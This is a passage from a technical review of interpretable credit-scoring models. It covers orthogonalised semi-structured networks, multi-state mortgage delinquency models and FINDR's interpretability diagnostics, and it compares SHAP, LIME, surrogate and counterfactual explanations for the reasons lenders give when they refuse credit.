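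The orthogonalised model's AUC is 0.020 below the free model's 0.883, probably because of training rather than the constraint that makes it readable. With 149,561 loans and far fewer structured columns, the orthogonalised model can express everything the free one can, by Rügamer's proof. Post-hoc orthogonalisation would have given the free model equally unique coefficients without changing its AUC.

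Batch size is one possible cause. After encoding, the loans had 921 columns. If all of these were in the structured part, the network would have contributed nothing during training with batches of 921 loans or fewer. A batch of 1,024 would have left the network's output only about a tenth of its independent directions, and leaving nine-tenths would have taken more than 9,000 loans per batch. The paper doesn't give a batch size. The gain of 0.010 suggests that the network did learn something, but a restriction of this kind would fit the results well.

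### Following loans from month to month

The study that Medina-Olivares and colleagues published in 2026 tracks what happens before default. Each month, a loan is in one of four states:

| State | Payments overdue | Possible moves in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 30 days | to 1 |
| 1 | 30–59 days | to 0 or 2 |
| 2 | 60–89 days | to 0, 1 or 3 |
| 3 | 90 days or more (default) | none |

A lender can use such a model to forecast how many loans will be two months behind next spring, or to decide which late payers to call first. Each of the six moves has its own logit:

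logit = intercept + linear terms + curve of loan age + orthogonalised network

The curve is a spline, and the linear terms cover the credit score, interest rate, loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the house price) and other facts recorded when the loan began. The network uses the same variables.

Each logit compares loans that made a particular move with loans that stayed where they were. A loan that is one month behind can catch up, fall further behind or stay put. If catching up is three times as likely as staying put, and falling further behind is twice as likely, the separate logits give probabilities of 75% and 67%, which add up to more than 100%. The correct division is 3:2:1, or 50% catching up, 33% falling further behind and 17% staying put. The paper derives exact formulas for this division. An actuarial approximation that treats time as continuous would give 50%,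 42% and 8%. In simulations with 100,000 loans, the exact formulas cut the mean squared error of the predicted default probabilities from 0.0055 to 0.0015.

The paper also tests whether the model estimates the structured part correctly, using simulated data on up to 100,000 loans over 36 months. Each move depended on two linear effects, two curves and an interaction x₁x₂, and the network was large enough to learn most of this alone. In 100 repeated fits, the estimated coefficients and curves clustered around the true ones, more tightly as the number of loans grew. This is good evidence that the projection stops the network from absorbing the structured effects. But the simulated variables were independent and centred on zero, so the interaction was uncorrelated with both x₁ and x₂. In credit data, borrowers with low scores pay higher interest rates, and an interaction between score and rate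 would change both coefficients.

### What the coefficients show

The real data consist of 95,893 loans for training, with first payments between March 2016 and February 2018, and 47,189 for testing, with first payments in the following year. The benchmark is an additive model with the same structured part and no network. Medina-Olivares and colleagues fitted both models with and without six economic indicators, including unemployment, mortgage rates and consumer confidence. These are some of the coefficients for the move from state 0 to state 1, in which a borrower first falls behind:

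| Variable | Additive | With network | Additive, economic indicators | With network, economic indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | −5.73 | −5.33 | −5.73 | −5.69 |
| Interest rate | 1.15 | 1.52 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Loan-to-value | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Company servicing the loan | 5.35 | 5.22 | 5.38 | 12.98 |
| Co-operative flat | −0.38 | −6.83 | −0.38 | −7.24 |

The numerical variables are rescaled, so the coefficients are best compared across each row. Credit score has the strongest effect in every version, and higher rates and larger loans raise the risk of falling behind. In the versions without economic indicators, however, adding the network raised the interest-rate coefficient by a third and nearly halved the loan-to-value coefficient. A lender that ranked its reasons by these coefficients could list them in a different order depending on which model it used.

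The last two rows are more worrying. The semi-structured model estimates that the odds of falling behind are more than 900 times lower for a co-operative flat than for an ordinary condominium. The 95% interval for the coefficient, −7.67 to −5.95, looks precise and excludes anything near the additive model's estimate. The paper attributes such results to the small number of loans in rare categories and to a shorter search for training settings, which tried 10 random configurations for this move and 200 for each of the others. Adding the economic indicators more than doubled the semi-structured model's coefficient for the servicing company but barely changed the additive model's, so coefficients can be unique and still change between fits.

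A readable model at least lets people notice oddities. According to the paper's key, the debt-to-income coefficients compare each band with borrowers at 40–65%. In the semi-structured model without economic indicators, borrowers at 30–40% have a coefficient of 0.31, which makes their odds of falling behind 36% higher than those of borrowers at 40–65%. The additive model has the same pattern, with a coefficient of 0.48. Yet the paper's text describes higher debt as raising the risk. Either the key names the wrong comparison band or both models assign lower risk to heavier debts, and a validator could ask which after a few minutes with the table.

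A positive coefficient does not always mean that a higher credit score makes a move more likely. Among borrowers already one month behind, the credit score has a positive coefficient both for catching up (2.26) and for falling two months behind (1.27), because each coefficient compares a move with staying in state 1, and good borrowers seldom stay there. For the loan above, with odds of 3 : 2 : 1, raising the rescaled credit score by 0.1 while holding the network's output fixed increases the chance of catching up from 50% to 53% and reduces the chance of falling further behind from 33% to 32%.

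The loan-age curves were similar in both models, so the network did not disturb this part of the model. Other things equal, late borrowers were most likely to catch up or fall further behind early in the loan's life, and both tendencies fell sharply after about 20 months. Moves from two months behind into default were also most common early on. These curves are easy to show to a validator.

### Accuracy by prediction span

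To test the predictions, the study takes a loan's state at one age and predicts its state 6 or 12 months later. With four possible end states, it averages the AUCs over all pairs of states:

| Loan age, months | Additive | With network | Additive, economic indicators | With network, economic indicators | Brier score, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.736 | 0.740 | 0.002 |
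| 12 to 18 | 0.791 | 0.800 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.004 |
| 18 to 24 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.005 |
| 6 to 18 | 0.708 | 0.715 | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.002 |
| 12 to 24 | 0.720 | 0.721 | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.004 |
| 18 to 30 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.730 | 0.723 | 0.005 |

Without economic indicators, the network improved the AUC by up to 0.012 for young loans and by almost nothing for older ones. The Brier scores are identical to three decimals, but nearly every loan is up to date at any given time, so the score would barely change if predictions improved for the few that aren't. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, was slightly worse with the network, at 0.008 against 0.005 for months 18 to 24. The paper gives no intervals for the AUCs. About one loan in 200 was behind at the end of the shortest span, so these figures probably depend on only a few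 hundred loans, and a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

Economic indicators did not help either model. For the additive model, they changed the AUC by no more than 0.006 in either direction, and with them the model did worse with its network than without it on three of the six spans. Sirignano and colleagues found unemployment to be the strongest variable, but their data covered two decades and they used local figures, so borrowers in different states faced different unemployment rates in the same month. In the 2026 study, the indicators vary only over time, so they can't help rank two loans of the same age that began in the same month. Medina-Olivares and colleagues suggest that the borrower's own record already contains most of the predictive information.

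The test is also easier than the phrase "out of time" suggests. The test loans are newer than the training loans and have a higher average interest rate (4.7% against 4.0%), but the training loans' payment records continue into the pandemic. The model therefore learned from months that came after much of the test period, information that a lender making these forecasts in 2019 would not have had.

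### Whether the network did anything

The training settings cast doubt on the network's contribution to these results. The search could choose between batches of 32 and 128 loan-months, and all 12 final models used 32. The structured part has 30 linear columns, or 36 with the economic indicators, plus an intercept and the columns of the loan-age curve. The paper describes a projection against all of these columns. If the software did this batch by batch, it would have removed the network's entire contribution, because a batch of 32 has fewer rows than there are columns.

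The model was fitted with deepregression. As Rügamer and colleagues explain, its projection by default omits the intercept and includes only structured terms whose variables the network also uses. The loan-age columns may therefore have been left out of the projection. Even so, the network would have had only two of 32 directions left without the economic indicators and none with them. Training also penalised large weights, which shrinks a network towards zero when larger weights don't improve accuracy, so the fitted model is effectively additive.

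Some of the results fit this explanation. With the economic indicators included, where the network should have had no room to contribute, the coefficients for credit score, interest rate and loan-to-value moved back close to the additive model's, and the gains in AUC mostly disappeared. The jump in the servicing-company coefficient doesn't fit, but training for that model stopped after only nine passes through the data, so it may not have converged. The paper attributes the early gains to nonlinear effects and interactions captured by the network, but they could also come from differences in how the two models were fitted. Refitting with batches of several hundred, or orthogonalising after training, would settle the question with little computation.

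A batch size of 128 would have left the network most of its capacity, but it did worse than 32 on validation data every time. This could mean there was little for a network to find in these variables, or only that small batches suited the linear part.

### What readability cost

In the cure study, the readable version had an AUC 0.020 below that of the unrestricted one, and most or all of that loss was probably avoidable. There is no comparable figure for the multi-state study because it has no unrestricted network. In that study, adding an orthogonalised network to an additive model gained at most 0.012, and the additive model was not a strong benchmark. Loan age was the only variable with a curve, and the credit score entered as a straight line. A lender could have tried curves for the other variables before turning to a network.

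Neither study shows how far a borrower could rely on the coefficients. The 2026 study does not report how large the neural residual is, a gap that Medina-Olivares and colleagues warn about in FINDR.

The studies also involve no refusals, because Freddie Mac's records contain only mortgages that a lender granted and then sold. Nobody knows how either model would score the applicants who were turned away. Neither study turns a score into reasons that a borrower could be given. Some of the strongest variables in the 2026 model would make strange reasons, such as the company that sold the loan to Freddie Mac or the company that collects the payments, which an applicant may not know and can do little about.

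The multi-state model also makes it harder to give reasons for a refusal, because it produces no single logit for default. A loan in state 0 has to pass through states 1 and 2 to reach default, and the model calculates the probability of default within a year by multiplying 12 monthly tables of transition probabilities. A credit score has six coefficients in this calculation, and its effect on the final probability is not the sum of any of them. A lender that refused someone on the basis of that probability would have to calculate each variable's contribution separately, even if the network contributed nothing.

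## Checking whether the coefficients account for the decisions

Orthogonalisation gives each coefficient a unique value, but that coefficient may still account for little of the score. In the five-applicant example, the structured part alone gives the applicant with the largest loan a PD of 8%, and the neural residual raises it to 40%, so the coefficient alone would not explain why the lender refused.

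In *Fairness by Design*, an early conference abstract on FINDR, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook promised a model that can clearly show how factors such as income directly influence credit decisions. In the more cautious full paper, from August 2026, Medina-Olivares and colleagues treat interpretability as something to measure in each fitted model and propose three diagnostics for it.

### How FINDR works

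FINDR, short for "flexible, interpretable deep regression", is a semi-structured model with a linear term for each variable and an orthogonalised neural residual. Its training can include a penalty for differences between groups of borrowers.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues compare FINDR with a logistic regression and with a plain network that has no structured part. They repeat each training run from ten random starts and report average results on a held-out fifth of the data.

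### The three diagnostics

The explained variability ratio is the structured part's share of the variation in the logit:

structured share = Var(structured part) / Var(logit)

For the five applicants, the structured part, −4 + 0.8x, has a variance of 1.28, and the neural residual, x² − 2, has a variance of 2.8. Because the two are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the logit's 4.08. The structured part's share is 1.28/4.08, or 0.31, so the coefficient accounts for less than a third of the variation in these applicants' scores.

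The decision disagreement rate compares two decisions about each borrower, one from the full model and one from the structured part alone:

disagreement rate = (borrowers on whom the two decisions differ) / (all borrowers)

Medina-Olivares and colleagues put the cut-off at a logit of 0, which is a PD of 50%. All five applicants fall below it on both scores, so the disagreement rate is zero. A lender that refuses anyone with a PD above 12% has its cut-off at a logit of −1.99. It would refuse the applicant with x = 2 under the full model (−0.4) but approve them under the structured part (−2.4), so the rate would be 1/5.

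The counterfactual sign error rate measures how often a coefficient points the wrong way. For one variable, the analyst moves every borrower by an amount δ in the direction that the coefficient treats as riskier, then rescores them with the full model:

sign-error rate = (borrowers whose logit falls after the move) / (all borrowers)

Setting δ = 1 raises each applicant's loan amount by one standard deviation. The logit then falls for two of the five applicants, those with x = −2 (from −3.6 to −5.8) and x = −1 (from −5.8 to −6.0), and rises for the other three, so the rate is 2/5.

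A lender that calculates this rate has to rescore the moved applicants with the stored adjustment from the original projection. If it projects again on the moved applicants, the new regression absorbs the change that the diagnostic should detect. The five residuals then stay the same, every logit appears to rise by exactly 0.8, and the sign-error rate falls to zero.

### Results on simulated and real borrowers

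Medina-Olivares and colleagues first simulated 10,000 borrowers with six variables. When the true logit was linear, the structured share was 1.000 and the disagreement rate was zero, so the network contributed almost nothing. When they added curves and interactions, the structured share fell to 0.56, and the structured part alone would have decided 12% of cases differently from the full model. The diagnostics therefore distinguished linear effects from curves and interactions, at least when the variables were nearly independent, as they were here.

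They then used eight public credit datasets. These are the results without the fairness penalty:

| Dataset | Borrowers | Default rate | AUC, logistic | AUC, FINDR | AUC, network | Structured share | Disagreement at 50% | Worst sign-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 30,000 | 22.1% | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.777 | 0.53 | 0.084 | 0.47 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6.7% | 0.669 | 0.850 | 0.856 | 0.40 | 0.034 | 0.22 |
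| South German | 1,000 | 30.0% | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.96 | 0.030 | 0.16 |
| MyHome | 7,000 | 40.0% | 0.615 | 0.616 | 0.610 | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.00 |
| Thomas | 1,225 | 26.4% | 0.589 | 0.597 | 0.603 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| PAKDD 2010 | 50,000 | 26.1% | 0.582 | 0.587 | 0.585 | 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.04 |
| Vehicle Loan | 233,154 | 21.7% | 0.631 | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.81 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| UK Credit | 30,000 | 4.0% | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.43 |

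On the Taiwan and Give Me Some Credit data, FINDR achieved nearly all of the network's gain over logistic regression, and its Brier scores also improved, from 0.144 to 0.135 and from 0.059 to 0.052 respectively. But the coefficients describe the score least well on these two datasets. On the Taiwan data, even the most reliable coefficient had the wrong sign for 9% of borrowers, and the least reliable had the wrong sign for 47%, close to chance.

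In four of the other datasets the structured share is above 0.93, so the coefficients come close to fully explaining the model. But FINDR beat logistic regression on those datasets by at most 0.008 AUC. On this evidence, the coefficients explain the model well mainly where a lender could use logistic regression instead with little loss of accuracy.

A high structured share can also mean that small batches disabled the network during training, which is possible for PAKDD 2010 because it has 51 variables. The plain network beat logistic regression by only 0.003 there, so there was probably little for a network to add, but the structured share alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

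### Was the linear baseline weak?

The most striking number in the table is the jump from 0.669 to 0.850 on Give Me Some Credit. Other researchers have fitted logistic regression to the same source with different preparation:

| Preparation of Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | Network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,000 borrowers, continuous variables standardised | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.187 |
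| 120,969 complete records | 0.694 | 0.816 | 0.122 |
| The same records, late-payment counts capped at eight, age left out | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.021 |

The middle row comes from *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (Chen, Ye and Ye, 2022), and the last from Chen and Ye. The cap, a single line of data cleaning, probably accounts for most of logistic regression's 0.085 improvement. This suggests that a few very large counts had flattened the straight line for everyone else.

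Chen and colleagues also show why a straight line fits these counts badly even without extreme values. The first late payment greatly raises the risk of default, while going from four to five hardly changes it. A scorecard can capture this because it gives each range of late payments its own points, as Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard does with the same data.

The Taiwan data show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues trained a second network to find the borrowers whom a first network classified correctly and a logistic regression did not. Of the borrowers it picked out, 93% were two months behind in the most recent month. Changing "two months" to "one month" for borrowers in that position moved the first network's predicted PD by 64.5 percentage points on average, a step that a single slope cannot represent.

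Readable models can capture most of these effects. Chen and Ye's additive model equalled their full network on both datasets. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* that adding simple threshold rules to logistic regression made it significantly more accurate on four real default datasets, and competitive with a random forest, a large ensemble of trees. The evidence isn't conclusive for FINDR, because Chen and Ye's networks had only two hidden units and used fewer borrowers, and nobody has published a comparison of a binned scorecard and FINDR on the same split of these data. But part of the 0.181 gain probably comes from data preparation, and part from curves that a scorecard could show on paper.

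This affects the diagnostics as well as the AUC. A structured share of 0.40 means that straight lines account for 40% of the variation in the logit, but the other 60% may still be explainable. For example, if utilisation and debt-to-income are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the two-variable model with the interaction 0.6ud has a structured share of 0.74 when the structured part contains straight lines and 0.91 when it contains curves, although every PD is identical. Medina-Olivares and colleagues note that smooth curves could replace FINDR's straight lines, and testing this on Taiwan and Give Me Some Credit would be the obvious next experiment.

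### Disagreement at a cut-off that lenders would use

A cut-off of 50% makes sense only for a lender that earns as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default. A lender that earns 6 on each repaid loan of 100 and loses 60 on each default breaks even at a PD of 6/66, or about 9%, and should refuse applicants above that.

In a portfolio with 4% defaults, few or no borrowers have a PD above 50%, so both versions of the model approve almost everyone at a 50% cutoff. The disagreement rate of 0.000 on UK Credit is therefore almost uninformative. Medina-Olivares and colleagues read it as a sign that the residual has little effect on decisions, but this holds only at that cutoff. The other two diagnostics suggest that the residual matters on this dataset, because it accounts for a quarter of the variation in the logit and the worst coefficient has the wrong sign for 43% of borrowers.

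The 3.4% disagreement rate on Give Me Some Credit may be high relative to the share of borrowers refused. When Chen and colleagues applied a 50% cut-off to 30,067 borrowers from that source, their network flagged only 671 (2.2%) and their logistic regression flagged 116. The logistic regression would therefore have approved at least 555 of the 671, or 83% of the people the network refused. If FINDR refuses about the same share of borrowers as that network, its full model and structured part disagree on at least 60% of the people whom either would refuse.

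The two-variable model shows how much the cut-off matters. Suppose utilisation and debt-to-income are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, and 10,000 people apply:

| Cut-off | Refused by the full model | Refused by the structured part alone | Decided differently | Full model's refusals that the structured part would approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD of 50% for both | 60 | 0 | 0.6% | 100% |
| PD of 12% for both | 560 | 170 | 4.0% | 71% |
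| 12% for the full model, 7.6% for the structured part | 560 | 560 | 1.9% | 17% |

The disagreement rate is almost seven times as high at 12% as at 50%. Even 4.0% looks small, because most applicants are safe under any version of the model. The last column matters more to refused applicants, since it shows that at 12% the coefficients would have approved 71% of them, including the applicant with u = 1 and d = 2.

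In the bottom row the structured part has a lower cut-off, so that it refuses as many people as the full model. The disagreement shrinks, which means the structured part ranks applicants much as the full model does but understates the risk of the worst ones. The same pattern appears in real data. In 99.7% of the Give Me Some Credit cases that Chen and colleagues' second network picked out, the main network predicted default and the logistic regression did not.

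In their own benchmark, Baesens and colleagues chose each model's threshold on validation data instead of using the conventional 50%. They balanced missed defaults against false alarms, so the threshold changes with the default rate, although it is not chosen to maximise the lender's profit.

### What a sign error does and doesn't reveal

The sign-error rate matters for advice to applicants. If a coefficient has the wrong sign for 47% of borrowers, a lender that tells people to reduce that variable will give many of them advice that worsens their score. But the published rates are hard to interpret because Medina-Olivares and colleagues give only the lowest and highest rate for each dataset, without naming the variables. The highest rate may belong to a variable whose coefficient is near zero, in which case its sign is mostly chance and it hardly affects any decision.

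The rate also counts a fall of 0.001 in the logit the same as a fall of 2. It depends on δ, for which the paper gives no value. In the five-applicant example, the rate is 0.4 when δ is one standard deviation and 0.2 when it is two, because the larger step moves the applicant with x = −1 past the bottom of the curve. The rate also varies between training runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the worst rate averaged 0.22 over the ten random starts with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some fitted models had very few sign errors and others had many.

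The fairness penalty also changes the coefficients. It pushes the scores of borrowers aged 25 or under towards those of older borrowers, separately among people who defaulted and people who repaid. In the simple simulation, only one variable's average differed between the groups. The penalty shrank that variable's coefficient towards zero and changed the others little. The coefficient then reflects both the variable's link with default and the correction for group differences, and a reader can't separate the two. In the simulation with curves and interactions, a penalty weight of 1 raised the worst sign-error rate from 0.04 to 0.42. On Vehicle Loan, a weight of 0.1 raised the structured share from 0.81 to 0.92 but lowered the AUC from 0.641 to 0.611. A lender that uses such a penalty should therefore run the diagnostics on the penalised model.

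### A check at the lender's own cut-off

Lenders already have a tool for comparing two models' decisions. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) describes how to compare an old score with a new one by counting the customers whom only one of them would approve. Experian's purpose is to see whether the new score brings in better customers, and in its worked example the share of bad accounts falls from 8.3% to 4.9%. The same count works for a semi-structured model if the lender treats the structured part as one score and the full model as the other. Together with the diagnostics above, it gives the following check:

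1. Take a recent sample of everyone who applied, including the people the lender refused, and keep it out of training. Score it with the stored adjustment.
2. Convert the lender's cut-off to a logit with ln(PD / (1 − PD)). If cut-offs differ between products, run the check for each.
3. Count the applicants whom the full model refuses, and find the share of them whom the structured part alone would approve. The denominator should be refusals, not all applicants.
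4. Lower the structured part's cut-off until it refuses the same number of people, and count the swaps. If few remain, the structured part has the right order and mainly understates the risk of the worst applicants.
5. For each variable, move the refused applicants by a step that they could realistically take, such as one fewer late payment, in the direction that the coefficient treats as safer. Count those whose logit rises by more than a small tolerance, say 0.05, and list the result beside the variable's name and coefficient.
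6. Retrain the model from several random starts and repeat steps 3 to 5.
7. Replace the straight lines in the structured part with bins or curves, refit and repeat.

The check doesn't use data on who defaulted, so it can't show whether the full model was right to refuse applicants whom the structured part would have approved. The lender can test that only on similar applicants it lent to.

Nobody has published a pass mark for these rates, so a lender should set its own before it sees the results. It also needs enough refusals in the sample. If there are only 100, and the structured part would also have refused all of them, the true share of unexplained refusals could still be about 3%. If the share stays high even with bins and curves in the structured part, the lender can't take its reasons for those refusals from the coefficients and has to explain the neural residual for each applicant.

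## Explaining an unrestricted network after training

If the coefficients don't account for a refusal, the lender has to work out the reasons from the model's predictions. A lender that trained a network with no structured part has to do this for every refusal. Post-hoc explanation methods alter an applicant's data, run the altered versions through the trained model and record how the score changes. They don't use the network's weights, so they also work on boosted trees, the models used in most published tests on credit data.

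Each method requires a choice that the data can't determine. SHAP needs a reference applicant, LIME needs a way of sampling, a surrogate model needs a population on which to imitate the network, and a counterfactual explanation needs a measure of distance.

### SHAP on the two-variable example

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, applies a 1953 rule for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In credit scoring, the players are the variables, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's logit and that of a reference applicant. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, 2022) applies the simplest version, Baseline Shapley, which uses a single reference person, to refusals.

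The refused applicant, with u = 1 and d = 2, has a logit of −1.0. The average applicant, with u = 0 and d = 0, has −4. To share out the gap of 3.0, turn the average applicant into the refused one, one variable at a time:

1. Raise utilisation first. The logit goes from −4 to −3.2, so utilisation adds 0.8. Debt-to-income then takes it to −1.0 and adds 2.2.
2. Start again with debt-to-income. The logit goes from −4 to −3.0, so debt-to-income adds 1.0, and utilisation then adds 2.0.
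3. Average the two figures for each variable. Utilisation contributes 1.4 and debt-to-income 1.6.

The contributions add up to exactly 3.0. Each variable keeps its own effect and takes half of the interaction's 1.2.

Because the method uses only predictions, rewriting the formula without changing the predictions doesn't change the contributions. One version of this model credited utilisation with 0.8 and the other with 1.4, and each credited the interaction with the difference, but both give 1.4 and 1.6 here. The same applies to semi-structured models, whose coefficients depend on which borrowers the lender used for the projection. These contributions depend instead on the reference applicant.

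With K variables there are more orders to average over:

contribution of j = Σ w(S) × [f(S and j) − f(S)]

w(S) = |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!

The sum runs over every set S of the other variables, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of variables in S. f(S) is the logit of a hypothetical applicant who has the refused applicant's values for the variables in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The weight w(S) is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly the variables in S come before j.

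The number of hybrids rises from four with two variables to 8.4 million with 23. If the model contains only pairwise interactions, Nair and colleagues show that four evaluations per pair are enough, or 1,012 for 23 variables. For a network that may combine any number of variables, software usually scores a sample of the hybrids and estimates the contributions from it, so two runs on the same applicant can differ slightly.

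### The reference applicant can change the main reason

The two comparison groups in the commentary to Regulation B, all applicants and those at or just above the pass mark, give different answers in the example. Everyone in this table would get a loan at the 12% cut-off:

| Reference applicant | Their PD | Gap in logit | Utilisation | Debt-to-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: u = 0, d = 0 | 1.8% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
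| Typical marginal approval: u = 0.5, d = 1.5 | 8.3% | 1.4 | 0.925 | 0.475 |
| Same debts, lower card use: u = 0.5, d = 2 | 11.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Same card use, lower debts: u = 1, d = 1 | 10.9% | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The main reason is debt-to-income when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but utilisation, by nearly two to one, when the comparison is with the marginal approval. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases. In the last two rows, the reference person matches the applicant on one variable, so the other is the only reason.

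Changing the reference applicant also reverses the order of the contributions in the plain logistic regression −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d, so the problem isn't particular to SHAP. Utilisation and debts contribute 0.8 and 1.0 against the average applicant, but 0.4 and 0.25 against the marginal one. Because of interactions, the contribution of utilisation in the full model also depends on the reference applicant's debts, not only on their utilisation, as in the regression.

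Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason for a refusal. They simulated credit records, trained boosted trees to predict default and refused the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had only just passed. They chose the 50 once at random and once by similarity to the applicant, as measured by the model's own trees. The main reason differed for 32% of refused applicants.

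One applicant, chosen as an extreme case, had a recent serious late payment and had used 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. The random group had also used 53% of their limits on average, so card debt contributed almost nothing (−0.07), while late payments contributed 1.87. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they had used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, card debt contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. This probably happens often in comparisons with similar people, because they tend to share the applicant's most distinctive problem, which then contributes much less to the explanation.

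### What correlated variables do

In practice SHAP usually compares the applicant with a whole population instead of one person. For variables that it hasn't yet set to the applicant's values, it averages the logit over other people's values. The interventional version takes those values from the whole population. The conditional version takes them only from people who share the values already set. If utilisation and debt-to-income are uncorrelated, both versions give 1.4 and 1.6. With bell curves and a correlation of 0.5, they differ:

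| Version, correlation of 0.5 | Gap in logit | Utilisation | Debt-to-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2.7 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Conditional | 2.7 | 0.525 | 2.175 |

People with d = 2 have an average utilisation of 1, the same as the applicant's. When the conditional version starts with debt-to-income, the expected utilisation is already 1, so utilisation adds nothing in that order.

The conditional version can assign a contribution to a variable that the model does not use. Suppose the model is −4 + 0.8u, and an applicant has average utilisation and d = 2. With the same correlation, the conditional version gives debt-to-income a contribution of 0.4 and utilisation −0.4. A US lender that listed debt-to-income as a reason on this basis would breach Regulation B, because the model did not score it.

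The interventional version avoids this, but it relies on the network's predictions for unlikely applicants, such as someone with very heavy debts and almost no card use. Few such people appear in the training data, so these predictions may be poor. Someone could also build a model that misleads these tools about how it treats real applicants.

Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish a fact's contribution to a score from how much information about default it adds to the rest of the record. For refused applicants in their simulation, card debt contributed 0.42 to the score gap on average but added only 0.19 once the rest of the record was known. They call the second figure useful to a credit analyst but not a reason for refusal. They also treat balance, limit and utilisation as one group, since changing one alone would describe a borrower who could not exist.

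### LIME and global surrogates

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the network in the neighbourhood of one applicant:

1. Generate many artificial applicants around the real one.
2. Score them all with the network.
3. Give more weight to those closest to the real applicant.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression to the scores and read the explanation from its coefficients.

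The sampling and the weights can change LIME's result greatly. For the refused applicant, if LIME works on the logit and scatters the artificial applicants evenly around u = 1 and d = 2, the slopes are 2.0 for utilisation and 1.1 for debt-to-income. If it scatters them around the average applicant and weights them almost equally regardless of distance, the slopes are close to 0.8 and 0.5.

The slopes still need to be translated into reasons. Utilisation ranks first by slope alone, but multiplying each slope by the applicant's distance from the average gives 2.0 for utilisation and 2.2 for debt-to-income, which reverses the order. These products total 4.2, well above the true gap of 3.0. Nair and colleagues rule out LIME for refusals when the refused applicant and the approved one are far apart, because a straight line that fits near one of them may not fit near the other.

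A global surrogate extends the idea to all applicants with one readable model that imitates the network's scores, like the additive copies that Schmid and colleagues fit. The lender then uses this copy to explain decisions. If utilisation and debt-to-income are uncorrelated, the best linear copy of the two-variable model is the formula without its interaction term. That copy would approve the refused applicant, so it can't explain the refusal.

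Post-hoc orthogonalisation fits the same straight lines as a linear surrogate but keeps the remainder as a neural residual instead of dropping it. Schwartz and colleagues avoid a mismatch between explanation and model by using SHAP only to choose variables from a boosted-tree model, then training a readable model on those variables. A lender could use the readable model to make the decisions.

### Counterfactual explanations

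A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The software tries altered versions of the applicant's data, keeps those that the model approves and reports the one closest to the original. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) counts as a particular appeal.

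Which approval is closest to the refused applicant depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance in standard deviations, the nearest approval is at about u = 0.58 and d = 1.81, a small change in both variables. If the software adds up the sizes of the changes, the nearest approval is at u = 0.50 with debt-to-income unchanged. Both measures count a one-standard-deviation change in card use as equal to one in debt-to-income, but the two are unlikely to be equally hard for most people to make.

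Nair and colleagues suggest using the nearest approval as the reference applicant for SHAP, perhaps after limiting the search to variables that the applicant can change. This ties the reasons to something the applicant could do. But the reference differs from one refusal to the next, which the lender may find hard to justify to people who compare their refusal letters.

### Do the explanations stay the same?

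*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) reported that poorly chosen settings could make LIME give a different explanation each time it ran on the same borrower in a credit model. Better settings made the explanations consistent, so the instability was partly due to tuning.

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores the stability of explanations for several kinds of model, without rebalancing the two outcomes in the data. On German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 applicants, LIME's stability index, where higher is more stable, was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. LIME scored lower than SHAP overall. But *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which used a different measure of stability, found LIME the most stable method on the same data. A lender should therefore ask how a vendor measured stability when the vendor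 claims its explanations are stable.

SHAP explanations can change when the lender retrains the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared boosted-tree models trained on the Taiwan card data. The strongest and weakest variables kept their ranks across models, but those in the middle often moved. The first reason in a notice is therefore fairly stable, while the third and fourth are less so.

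None of this is strong evidence about portfolios where default is rare. About 30% of the borrowers in German Credit and 22% of those in the Taiwan data defaulted, while many lenders have default rates below 5%. Stability is probably worse at those lower rates, since adding or removing a few defaulters can change the fitted model.

### Do the methods agree?

SHAP and LIME broadly agree on which variables matter but disagree about their order. In a credit-risk model with 17 variables, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that the two methods shared eight of their top ten variables. The rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, which is not distinguishable from chance with so few variables. LIME's top variable, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. On the German Credit dataset, the 2025 comparison found that the methods shared six of their top ten variables.

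The 2026 paper also reports that, for the typical borrower, it took six variables to account for 80% of the total absolute SHAP contributions. A list of four reasons, the most that the CFPB thinks useful, therefore leaves out a sizeable part of the explanation even when all four are right.

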